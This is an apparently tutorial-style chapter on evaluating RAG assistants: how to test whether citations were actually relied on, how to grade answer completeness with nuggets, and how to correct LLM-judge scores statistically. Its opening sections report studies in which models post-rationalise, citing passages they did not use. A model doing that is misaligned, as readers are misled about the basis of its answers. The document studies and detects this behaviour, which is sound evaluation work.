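Even a judge that assesses support perfectly can't tell whether the model used the cited passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation faithful only if the passage was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In the paper's example of Germany's capital, the model answered from memory and found the document afterwards, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The citation therefore meets only the first two conditions.

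A nurse checking today's dose may not care whether the assistant relied on the passage it cites, since a passage that supports the answer is useful either way. Reliance matters when the corpus changes. Suppose the assistant knows a medicine's dose limit from training and always cites the current guideline for it. Its citations will pass every support check until the hospital lowers the limit. The assistant may then give the old figure and cite a guideline that contradicts it. A support judge should catch that error, but the pharmacy could have found the problem earlier with a test of reliance.

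*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* tested Command R+, Cohere's model for writing cited answers, for post-rationalisation by planting words in its source passages. The model first answered questions from five passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from a cited statement, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. They reasoned that a model that now cited the altered passage was only matching words, because a bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" isn't evidence for anything. When the new answer repeated the statement, Command R+ cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was unrelated.

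Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the planted words. In one case the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

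For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited before, the citation moved in 9–15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia and 3% on a set drawn from other web pages, far below 57%. One reason may be that Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original citation, whereas Command R+ could cite both. The models and the planted phrases also differed.

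The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The test selected passages that the answer already cited, so if a tester counts any citation of the passage, the rate is 100% even without the planted words. The 79–90% rate with the planted words therefore doesn't show that they caused the citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the planted words accounted for 11–20% of cases.

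They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them slightly more often on the set of web pages. The rewards didn't depend on citations, so training didn't select for better ones. In this test the agents worked from fixed passages, so the result might differ when they run their own searches.

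A moved citation has more than one possible explanation. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. The model may also have used the right passage to write the answer and matched words only when it chose the citation. That would make the citation unreliable, but it would not show that the answer came from memory.

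Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for more direct signs. Dassen and colleagues measured how strongly two parts of a Llama model contributed when it wrote a citation: the attention layers, which draw information from the documents, and the feed-forward layers, which supply much of what the model learned in training. The feed-forward layers contributed more to correct citations than to incorrect ones. They suggest that the model was using its stored knowledge to confirm what was in the documents. If so, use of stored knowledge is not in itself a sign of a bad citation. Their labels record whether the document supports the sentence, so the method detects unsupported citations but doesn't establish whether the model relied on the source.

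The pharmacy can run a simpler test by changing the evidence. In a test copy of the corpus, the testers change the limit for a well-known medicine from 40 mg to 35 mg wherever it appears, including in summary tables, and ask the question again. An assistant that relies on the guideline should now answer 35 mg. If it still answers 40 mg and cites the edited passage, it is probably answering from memory, and the support judge should fail that citation. The testers also need a control run with the original corpus, as they did when they supplied passages by hand.

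## How is the completeness of a long answer graded?

An answer with a supporting citation for every sentence can still omit something the reader needs. To measure completeness, testers list the short facts, called nuggets, that a good answer should contain and check each answer against the list.

### The 2003 method

NIST developed nugget grading for questions that call for several facts rather than one, such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?" *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot with 25 questions and eight systems. For each question, an assessor listed the nuggets, which are facts that a person can mark as present or absent in a response. The assessor labelled a nugget "vital" if a good definition had to contain it, then checked every response for every nugget. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the vital nuggets were his work as an actor,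 his accident and his treatment. One response contained two of these three, so its recall was 2/3.

Recall alone would give a perfect score to a system that returned the whole corpus. The usual remedy is to measure precision as well, here the share of a response's facts that are on the list, but the assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in a response. NIST used length instead. Each nugget in a response, vital or not, earned an allowance of 100 characters. Precision *P* was 1 for a response within its allowance, and otherwise the allowance divided by the length. The final score combined precision with recall *R*:

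score = 26*PR* ÷ (25*P* + *R*)

This formula treats recall as five times as important as precision, so the penalty for length is mild. A response with a recall of 2/3 scores 0.68 if it stays within its length allowance and 0.66 if it is twice the allowed length.

Two assessors, one from each of two groups, graded every question independently. The two groups ranked the eight systems in the same order, except for two systems with nearly equal scores, but the best system averaged 0.69 with one group and 0.76 with the other. NIST adopted the method in the main question-answering task of TREC 2003, which NIST's *Proceedings* for that year list as including definition questions.

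### From nuggets to a score

Suppose the pharmacists write five nuggets for "How should an adult take zelmoprane?" The assistant replies, "Start with 10 mg a day and do not exceed 40 mg a day. The limit is lower in severe kidney disease. Take it at the same time each day."

| Nugget | Importance | In the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| The starting dose is 10 mg a day | vital | fully |
| The maximum is 40 mg a day | vital | fully |
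| The maximum is 20 mg a day in severe kidney disease | vital | partly |
| Do not take it during pregnancy | vital | no |
| Take it at the same time each day | okay | fully |

The TREC RAG Track's main completeness measure is the **strict vital score**, the share of vital nuggets fully present in the answer. The reply scores 2/4 = 0.5. Half credit for the kidney nugget would raise this to 0.63. Strict scoring suits the pharmacy better, because a nurse who reads that the limit is "lower" still doesn't know what it is.

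The score is coarse when a question has few vital nuggets, and here one changed label would move it by 0.25. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, found that the median system scored zero on 22 of the 50 definition questions in TREC 2003, and on 44 of 75 similar questions in 2005. For the target "F16", the only vital nugget was that the first F16s were built in 1974, so a response that omitted this fact would score zero even if it gave many other useful facts about the aircraft.

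People also disagree about which nuggets are vital. Lin and Demner-Fushman had nine more people label the importance of the same nuggets, and proposed weighting each nugget by how many people called it vital. With enough people, this reduced the number of questions with a median score of zero to 17 in 2003 and 27 in 2005. Adding a second person's labels made the system rankings reflect everyone's opinions significantly better, but adding more people helped little. The pharmacy could therefore have two pharmacists label each nugget's importance.

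### How AutoNuggetizer works

Nugget grading takes a lot of human time, because someone has to write a list for every question and then read every answer. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated both jobs for the 2024 RAG Track with a system called AutoNuggetizer, which used GPT-4o. The process has four steps, and people can take over at any of them:

| Step | What the software does | What people can do |
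|---|---|---|
| Judge documents | A model-based program called UMBRELA grades their relevance, and the software keeps those at least related to the question | Grade the documents themselves |
| Draft nuggets | GPT-4o reads the documents in batches and updates one list of up to 30 nuggets, each 1–12 words long | Edit the draft, or write a list from scratch |
| Rank nuggets | GPT-4o orders the list by importance and labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the software keeps the top 20 | Decide which nuggets are vital |
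| Assign nuggets | GPT-4o reads each answer and labels up to ten nuggets at a time as fully, partly or not present | Read the answers and assign the labels |

NIST's assessors edited the drafts for some questions and wrote their own lists for others. When editing, they received 30 draft nuggets without importance labels and could delete, combine or add nuggets. Editing took about an hour per question, compared with about two and a half hours for writing a list from scratch. The assessor who prepared a question's list also checked the answers against it, without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

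A tester who reuses the system should read its prompts first. The drafting prompt instructs the model to prefer nuggets with "more interesting information", which is a poor rule for a pharmacy because the list has to include facts that may be dull, such as a limit for patients with kidney disease.

### One answer, two scores

Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) show in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* how far automatic and human grading can diverge on one answer. The question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. The automatic list had nine vital nuggets, and GPT-4o found four of them fully present, for a score of 0.44. The assessor's edited list had six vital nuggets, and the assessor found only one in the same answer, for a score of 0.17.

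The scores differed partly because the lists did. The model had treated the exchange of slaves for firearms as vital, while the assessor considered it useful but not vital, so the answer's mention of guns earned no credit under the assessor's strict vital score. The two graders also disagreed about a nugget that was on both lists, which said that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The answer said that rulers took captives to the coast but didn't mention forts. GPT-4o marked the nugget as fully present, and the assessor marked it as absent.

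### Agreement at TREC 2024

These differences partly cancelled out when Pradeep and colleagues averaged each system's scores over many questions. They compared automatic and human grading of 45 runs, using the strict vital score. In their initial results, on 21 questions, Kendall's tau between the two rankings of runs was 0.78. The final results covered 56 questions:

| How assessors prepared the nuggets | Questions | Tau for whole runs |
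|---|---|---|
| Edited GPT-4o's draft | 36 | 0.89 |
| Wrote their own list | 20 | 0.73 |

If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.89 means that the automatic and human rankings agree on the order of 94% of pairs of runs, and a tau of 0.73 means they agree on 86%. For comparison, when Lin and Demner-Fushman replaced only NIST's vital labels with another person's, the new ranking of systems had an average tau of 0.88 to 0.92 with the official one.

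The lower agreement with handwritten lists may be partly due to the smaller number of questions, since tau fell from 0.89 to 0.83 on a subset of 20 questions with edited drafts. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain the rest, because assessors who start from a model's draft may end up with a list that resembles it. If so, 0.89 overstates how well the automatic method reproduces independent human judgment.

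Agreement was much weaker on single questions. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the runs separately for each question and averaged the resulting taus, they got between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the nuggets and the scoring rule. At those values, the automatic and human rankings put about 68–77% of pairs of runs in the same order, compared with 50% expected for random rankings.

### Why averages agree better than single answers

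Suppose the pharmacists would score assistant A 0.10 higher than assistant B on every question. The automatic grader measures this gap with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.25, the effect of changing one label when there are four vital nuggets. On a single question, the grader scores B higher about 34% of the time. Over 25 questions, the standard deviation of the average error falls to 0.25/√25 = 0.05, and the grader gives B the higher average only about 2% of the time.

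This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and favour neither assistant.

The pharmacy can therefore use automatic nugget scores to choose between assistants that differ clearly, but not to decide whether last night's answer about zelmoprane was complete. Pradeep and colleagues also say their method is inadequate for debugging individual answers. If the assistant scores 0.25 on one question, a pharmacist should read the answer and the nugget list before anyone changes the software.

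Agreement on single questions improves when people control the list of nuggets. When assessors edited the nuggets and only the assignment step was automated, the average tau rose from 0.49 to 0.66. In this setup, the model looks for the listed facts in an answer but doesn't decide which facts matter.

A high tau over many systems can also hide poor agreement about the best ones, because weak systems are easy to tell apart from strong ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, cite an experiment by Clarke and Dietz in which tau between automatic and manual assessment was 0.89 for 75 systems but 0.51 for the top 20. The lower figure is more relevant to a pharmacy choosing between two good assistants.

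High agreement on whole runs isn't guaranteed either. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a separate evaluation of reports written from news in four languages. Although people wrote the nuggets, tau between automatic and human rankings by nugget coverage was only 0.55. RAGTIME counts a nugget only if the citations support the sentence that contains it, so errors in judging support also affect the ranking.

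### How scores moved at TREC 2025

For the 2025 RAG Track, four models drafted nuggets and GPT-4.1 merged their lists. GPT-4.1 also took over the assignment of nuggets to answers. Upadhyay and colleagues report results for 22 questions under several combinations of human and automatic work. One run, LAS-agentic-RAG-agent, received four different strict vital scores for the same answers:

| Who judged the documents | Who prepared the nuggets | Who assigned them | Score |
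|---|---|---|---|
| People | Models, then people edited | People | 0.37 |
| People | Models, then people edited | Model | 0.50 |
| People | Models | Model | 0.53 |
| Model | Models | Model | 0.41 |

The first two rows use the same nuggets, so the rise from 0.37 to 0.50 comes entirely from the assignment step. All 20 runs that assessors graded by hand scored higher when GPT-4.1 assigned the nuggets, with an average of about 0.34 instead of 0.25. The increase varied from 0.03 to 0.16, which changed the order of some runs. LAS-agentic-RAG-selector scored 0.30 to uema2lab_B4's 0.33 under human assignment, but 0.46 to 0.43 under automatic assignment.

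The fully automatic score of 0.41 is the closest to the human score for this run, probably because two differences offset each other. GPT-4.1 assigned nuggets leniently, while the nuggets drawn from model-selected documents were apparently harder to satisfy than those drawn from human-selected ones. But across runs, the strict vital scores from full automation agreed least with the human scores, and those from automating only the assignment agreed most.

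In 2024 the bias had gone the other way, and Pradeep and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o was stricter than people. On the nuggets that assessors had edited, people marked 35.6% as fully present and GPT-4o only 27.2%. Much of this gap arose because GPT-4o marked 18.7% of nuggets as partly present, compared with 6.6% for people, and partial matches earn nothing under strict scoring. Giving half credit for partial matches would shrink the gap from 8.4 percentage points to about 2.

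The reversal in 2025 could be due to the change in model, nuggets or assessors, or to the longer questions. Pradeep and colleagues had warned that their finding might hold only for their model and prompt. They also had only one person's labels for each answer, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap was ordinary disagreement between people.

The pharmacy should therefore compare completeness scores only if they come from the same nuggets and the same grader. With a pass mark of 0.45, LAS-agentic-RAG-agent would have failed when humans graded it and passed when GPT-4.1 graded it against the same nuggets.

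### What a nugget score misses

A strict vital score counts only the listed nuggets an answer contains, so false additions don't lower it. For example, the reply "40 mg a day, or 60 mg if symptoms persist" gets full credit for the nugget about the maximum dose, despite the false addition. The 2003 length penalty discouraged padding but treated a false sentence like any other text of the same length. The RAG Track instead limits answers to 400 words, but longer answers within that limit still tended to score higher in the initial 2024 results.

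*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes "avoid" nuggets, which lower the score of an answer that contains them. The pharmacists could add "an adult may take 60 mg a day" as an avoid nugget. These nuggets catch only errors that someone has thought of, so the pharmacy still needs its dose check and its support judge.

Nugget scores also don't measure balance. Suppose a nurse asks for the arguments for and against reducing the starting dose for frail patients, and the list has five vital nuggets in favour and two against. An answer with all five in favour and none against scores 5/7, the same as a much fairer answer with three in favour and both against.

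Upadhyay and colleagues address part of this problem with a second measure, sub-narrative coverage. They divide each question into parts, match the nuggets to the parts, and count a part as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of its nuggets. If the arguments for and against were separate parts, the one-sided answer would cover one part and the other answer would cover both. But one argument is enough to cover a side, even if the answer omits the rest. Under human grading, answers from LAS-agentic-RAG-agent covered 65% of the parts but fully contained only 37% of the vital nuggets.

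An answer gets no credit for good content that is missing from the nugget list. In the 2003 pilot, assessors read all the systems' responses before finishing a list, so they could add a fact that only one system had found. AutoNuggetizer drafts its list from documents and sometimes drops vital nuggets to stay within its limit of 20. If the zelmoprane assistant correctly warns of an interaction that the pharmacists forgot to list, they should add it and regrade every saved answer, including those from rival assistants.

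Duplicate nuggets distort the score by counting one fact twice. *DoGMaTiQ* avoids this by writing nuggets as questions with lists of acceptable answers. "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" can accept both 305 feet and 93 meters, which might otherwise become two nuggets. The format also records whether an answer needs all the listed items or just one. For the pharmacy, "What is the adult maximum?" needs one correct amount, but "Which patients need a lower limit?" may need every group.

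### Who should write the nuggets?

Dietz argues that experts should decide what matters and that the model should only look for it. People who edit a machine's draft can anchor on what it says. NIST's assessors spent an hour on each draft, which suggests that they did more than approve it, but even careful editors can overlook a fact that the draft omits.

In Dietz's prototype, the expert reads anonymised answers in random order, highlights important passages or writes notes, and marks each point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. A model then turns the notes into clearly worded nuggets, which the expert can edit. Before accepting a nugget, the expert can see which answers the model would match to it. If the nugget "the limit is lower in kidney disease" matches answers that give no figure, the pharmacist can add "20 mg a day" to it. The paper doesn't test whether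 the tool produces better lists than editing does.

The argument for drafting nuggets automatically is that it saves time. At TREC's rates, lists for 100 questions would take about 250 hours to write by hand and 100 hours to edit. *DoGMaTiQ* drafts question-and-answer nuggets from documents without human help, and its nuggets ranked systems much as human-written ones did (tau 0.73). Agreement with fully manual grading was weaker (0.51). Systems could also reproduce model-written nuggets, even after people have filtered them, according to *Insider Knowledge* (2026). A later section covers systems built around nuggets.

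The pharmacy can have pharmacists write the vital nuggets for questions about doses, where a missing fact could harm a patient, and have them edit a model's draft for questions about storage or ordering. A question about one short guideline should take far less time than the two and a half hours at TREC, where assessors had to combine facts from many web documents.

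## How can a reported score be corrected for the judge's mistakes?

Suppose the pharmacy's LLM judge reads 1,000 replies from assistant A and passes 660. This 66% pass rate may differ from the share of replies that were good. If the testers know how often the judge passes bad replies and fails good ones, they can use the pass rate to estimate the share that were good.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

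The passed replies include both good ones and bad ones that the judge passed by mistake. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it passes 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. If A gives 600 good replies and 400 bad ones, the judge passes 540 of the good ones and 120 of the bad ones, for a total of 660.

The earlier formula for a judge's pass rate describes this mixture. With θ for the true share of good replies and *p* for the raw pass rate, it is

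*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, Youden's J, is 0.6 here. For A, the formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

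The method corrects only the average score. It gives an estimate that about 120 of the 660 passes were false, but it can't identify which ones, so it doesn't help the nurse who receives one of those wrongly passed answers.

The correction can also give an impossible score. If the judge had passed only 28% of the replies, the corrected score would be −3%. This judge passes 30% of bad replies, so even an assistant that never gave a good reply should score about 30%. A corrected score below zero means either that the sample scored low by chance or that the judge's error rates don't apply to these replies.

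### Why weak systems usually score too high

With the same judge, raw scores run from 30% to 90% while true scores run from 0% to 100%:

| True share of good replies | Raw pass rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +22 |
| 40% | 54% | +14 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

A weak system gives the judge many bad replies to pass by mistake and few good ones to reject. A strong system does the opposite. The two kinds of error cancel when

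θ = (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

which is 0.3/0.4 = 75% for this judge. The crossing point depends on which error is more common. A strict judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95 has its crossing point at 14%, so it would underrate almost every system anyone would consider using.

Von Däniken and colleagues provide an example from grounded question answering. Three small models with the same search method answered 30–33% of a set of two-passage questions correctly. GPT-4o mini, as the judge, put them at 52–57%. (The paper's table of judge errors gives the true figure as 21% for all three, but that doesn't fit the error rates beside it. The 30–33% comes from the paper's main results and does fit.)

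### When the correction changes the winner

Now suppose the judge passes 72% of assistant B's replies. With the same error rates, B's corrected score is (0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 70%. The correction increases B's lead over A from 6 points to 10.

This assumes that the judge is as good at catching B's mistakes as A's. If its specificity on B's replies is instead 0.5, then J is 0.4 and B's corrected score is (0.72 + 0.5 − 1)/0.4 = 55%, which is below A's.

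A difference like this could easily arise if B's bad replies look more convincing. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, GPT-5.5 compared pairs of answers with the same content and chose the one with added citation formatting 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. That experiment used pairs rather than pass/fail grades, but it suggests that an assistant that displays more citations might collect more false passes. (The next section covers such biases.)

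### The margin of error

The corrected score is less certain than the raw one, because the testers have only estimated the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁] ÷ J²

where *n* is the number of test answers, *m*₀ the number of bad answers in the calibration set and *m*₁ the number of good ones. The first term comes from the choice of test answers, and the other two from the limited number of labels. Dividing by J² inflates all three, by a factor of about 2.8 when J is 0.6 and 25 when J is 0.2.

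With 1,000 test answers and 100 labels of each kind, A's raw score is 66% plus or minus 3 points, while its corrected score is 60% plus or minus 10 points. Testing more answers would help very little, because even with an unlimited number, uncertainty about the judge would leave a margin of about 8 points.

The narrow margin on the raw score is misleading because it is centered on the wrong number. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, 10,000 times at each of 21 true scores. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except near the crossing point. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. To compute the interval for small samples, they add one success and one failure to each calibration count, so that a judge with no errors in 20 labels doesn't count as perfect.

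The same approach works for grades with more than two levels, such as TREC's full, partial and no support. The testers then need a table showing how often the judge gives each label to answers at each true level. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that overused the middle of a six-level scale. It put 312 of 1,000 items in a middle category that should have had 250, and the correction reduced that count to about 265. But more levels mean more error rates to estimate, so the testers need labelled answers at every level.

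### Which answers to label

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between good and bad answers. For a fairly accurate judge, the interval is narrowest when

*m*₀ ÷ *m*₁ ≈ √[(1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The first factor increases the number of labels for whichever kind of reply the judge gets wrong more often, and the second increases it for whichever kind is more common in the test. For assistant A, the rule splits 200 labels almost evenly, with 94 for bad replies and 106 for good ones. For an assistant with 90% good replies and a raw score of 84%, it assigns 50 labels to bad replies and 150 to good ones, which reduces the margin from 9.7 to 8.4 points.

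The testers don't know the error rates in advance, so they first label a small pilot set, for example ten answers of each kind, and use its results in the formula. Bad replies are hard to collect for this set because a pharmacist has to label a reply to know whether it is bad. Testers could reuse known bad replies from older versions, but the judge may catch those at a different rate than the current version's mistakes.

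The rule also minimises only the uncertainty in the overall score. If the pharmacy mainly wants to know how many dangerous replies the judge misses, it should label more bad replies than the rule suggests.

### Would human labels alone do better?

If the pharmacists label 200 randomly chosen replies from A and ignore the judge, the margin of error is about 7 points, smaller than the 10 points they got by using 200 labels to calibrate the judge.

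Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches in general. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited test answers, their condition implies that J must be at least 0.71 for the corrected score to be more precise than a score from the same number of human labels. The threshold is higher if the true score is far from 50%. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark that compares answers, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

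This comparison leaves out the labeling that a calibrated judge can save on later versions. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the pharmacy can reuse the same 200 labels to correct those versions' scores, whereas purely human scoring needs new labels for each version.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference or PPI, doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. The pharmacists label a random sample of A's replies, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger set. The testers then subtract the judge's average error on the sample from its score on the larger set:

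estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 66% of the 1,000 unlabelled replies and 64% of the 200 labelled ones, while the pharmacists pass 57% of the 200. The judge's pass rate on the labelled replies is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 66 − 7 = 59%.

If the judge is poor, this can be less precise than ignoring it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this problem by adding a weight λ:

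estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

When λ is 1 this is ordinary PPI, and when λ is 0 it is the human result alone. The term in brackets estimates whether the labelled sample was harder or easier than the rest. Here the judge's pass rate was 2 points lower in the sample, which suggests that the pharmacists got a slightly harder set and that their 57% should go up a little. The size of the increase depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the pharmacists' labels.

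For pass/fail grades with *n* unlabelled and *m* labelled replies, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best weight as

λ = [*n*/(*n* + *m*)] × θ(1 − θ) × J ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

For assistant A, λ is about 0.53, so the estimate is 57 + 0.53 × 2, or about 58%. If the judge is useless, J and λ are both 0, and the estimate uses only the human labels.

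Their variance formulas give these margins for A, with 200 randomly chosen labels and 1,000 other replies:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 9.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 6.8 points |
| PPI | 6.5 points |
| PPI++ | 5.6 points |

The judge's 1,000 verdicts therefore improve the estimate about as much as 94 extra human labels would. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that for pass/fail grades PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be with the same data.

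However many replies the judge grades, the margin can't fall below √(1 − *r*²) times the margin from human labels alone, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For A, *r* is 0.62, so the limit is 5.3 points. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) points out that the best weight is also closely related to *r*.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rival models. They used a tenth of the votes, between 41 and 49 in each comparison, as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27–30 points wide for PPI++, 35–44 for PPI and 76–96 for Rogan-Gladen, which is most of the scale. The usual formula gives intervals of about 24–26 points from the labelled votes alone, so these judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added no precision.

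### ARES

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of PPI for retrieval systems. It uses a language model to write questions and answers from the corpus, including deliberately wrong ones, and trains three small judges on them. One grades whether the retrieved passage is relevant to the question, one whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and one whether the answer addresses the question. PPI then corrects each judge's scores with a set of human labels, which they found must contain at least 150.

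The ARES paper tested its rankings on nine imitation systems whose true success rates ran from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. With 300 human labels in total, ARES ranked the systems more accurately than a method that used 150 labels for each system, or 1,350 in total. Its Kendall's tau was 0.08 higher on average.

The nine imitation systems mixed right and wrong examples in different proportions, so the judge faced the same kinds of mistake in all of them. This favours a method that uses one set of labels for every system, because real assistants differ in the mistakes they make. But ARES also did well on real combinations of search methods and language models, where its 95% intervals were 6–7 points wide on average and contained the true score more than 95% of the time.

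A corrected average can be accurate even if the judge is often wrong. On one set of answers that people had labeled as supported or not, the ARES judge was right 62.5% of the time, but ARES estimated that 47.8% of the answers were supported, close to the true 45.8%. The method worked badly when the task changed completely. Judges trained on English questions ranked systems poorly in other languages (tau 0.33) and on computer code (0.28).

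### When the labelled answers differ from the test answers

PPI needs the labelled replies to be a random sample of the replies being scored. A calibration set with extra bad replies, which the pharmacy needs to measure specificity, is not a random sample.

Suppose half the labelled replies are bad, compared with 40% of A's replies in the test. The judge passes 60% of the labelled set and the pharmacists pass 50%, so PPI subtracts 10 points from the judge's 66% for A and gets 56% instead of the true 60%. PPI++ gets 53%, because it relies more on the pharmacists' 50%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 60%, because it uses the judge's separate error rates on good and bad replies, which don't depend on how many of each are in the labelled set.

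Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. In their simulation, the true test score was 50%, and the share of good answers in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed accurate throughout, while PPI and two other methods were wrong whenever that share was not 50%.

However, their simulation kept the judge's error rates constant, as the Rogan-Gladen correction assumes. If a new version of the assistant makes subtler mistakes, the judge's specificity falls and the old correction is wrong, as with assistant B. PPI++ avoids this problem if the pharmacists label a random sample of the new version's replies. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of answers could change the error rates, and suggest measuring those rates separately for groups such as short and long answers.

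The choice therefore depends mainly on which replies were labelled. If they are a fresh random sample, PPI++ is more precise and requires fewer assumptions. If the pharmacy chose them to include many bad replies, or collected them last month when the assistant was worse, Rogan-Gladen is safer, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. A third option is to record each reply's chance of selection and give more weight to the kinds of reply that the sample underrepresents. Chen and colleagues sketch such a weighted formula but leave changes between the two sets of answers to future work.

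### One calibration for several systems

Reusing one set of labels for several assistants saves money and also seems to make comparisons more precise. If A and B share the same estimated error rates, the corrected difference is simply the raw difference divided by J:

θ(B) − θ(A) = [*p*(B) − *p*(A)] ÷ J

In the example, this is 6/0.6 = 10 points, with a margin of about 7 using shared calibration. With a separate calibration set of 200 labels for each assistant, the margin would be about 13.5, so the same 10 points would no longer look decisive.

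Dividing by J can't change the sign of the difference, so if the raw scores put the wrong assistant ahead, a shared correction keeps it ahead and widens its lead. When the judge's specificity on B is really 0.5, A is 5 points better, but the shared calibration puts B 10 points ahead.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem with simulations and real data. In the simulations, one model was truly 5 points better than the other, and J was 0.3 for the weaker model's answers. As Fiedler raised J for the stronger model's answers, the error from sharing one calibration grew steadily. By the time the two values of J were 0.3 apart, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. With PPI++ and separate labels for each model, the intervals contained the true difference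 close to the intended 95% of the time.

The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. This isn't a grounded task, since the models answer without documents. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were as follows (differences are Gemma's score minus Qwen's, in points, with 95% intervals):

| | Maths | Biology |
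|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma's answers | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw difference | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

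In biology, Gemma was almost 5 points better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. That figure is the raw difference of −12.7 divided by 0.38, the J on Qwen's answers. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal, with J values of 0.18 and 0.53. PPI++ was the only method to identify the better model with either judge, but it greatly overstated the lead.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. In biology, the intervals for both judges excluded zero, which was a clear warning against using a shared correction. In maths, the check gave no such clear warning, but the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. Small differences in a judge's error rates are enough to determine which of two nearly equal models appears better. The check also needs human labels for every system, which removes much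 of the saving from sharing a correction.

Von Däniken and colleagues' figures suggest that grounded systems have the same problem. The judge's specificity was 0.68 on Qwen's answers, 0.62 on Gemma's and 0.57 on Apertus's. Qwen was slightly more accurate than the others, with 33% of its answers correct, against 32% for Gemma and 30% for Apertus. The judge's raw scores reversed this order, with 52% for Qwen, 55% for Gemma and 57% for Apertus. Correcting Apertus's score with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers would give 40%, while using the error rates on Apertus's own answers gives about 31%.

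### How much did judges add in grounded systems?

Von Däniken and colleagues also tested how much a judge's verdicts add to human labels. Their method, RAT, is a Bayesian model that jointly estimates how often the search succeeds, how often the system abstains and how often its answers are correct. It treats the judge's verdicts as noisy evidence about the true labels. They started with 200 human-labelled answers from Apertus and added up to 5,000 verdicts from GPT-4o mini.

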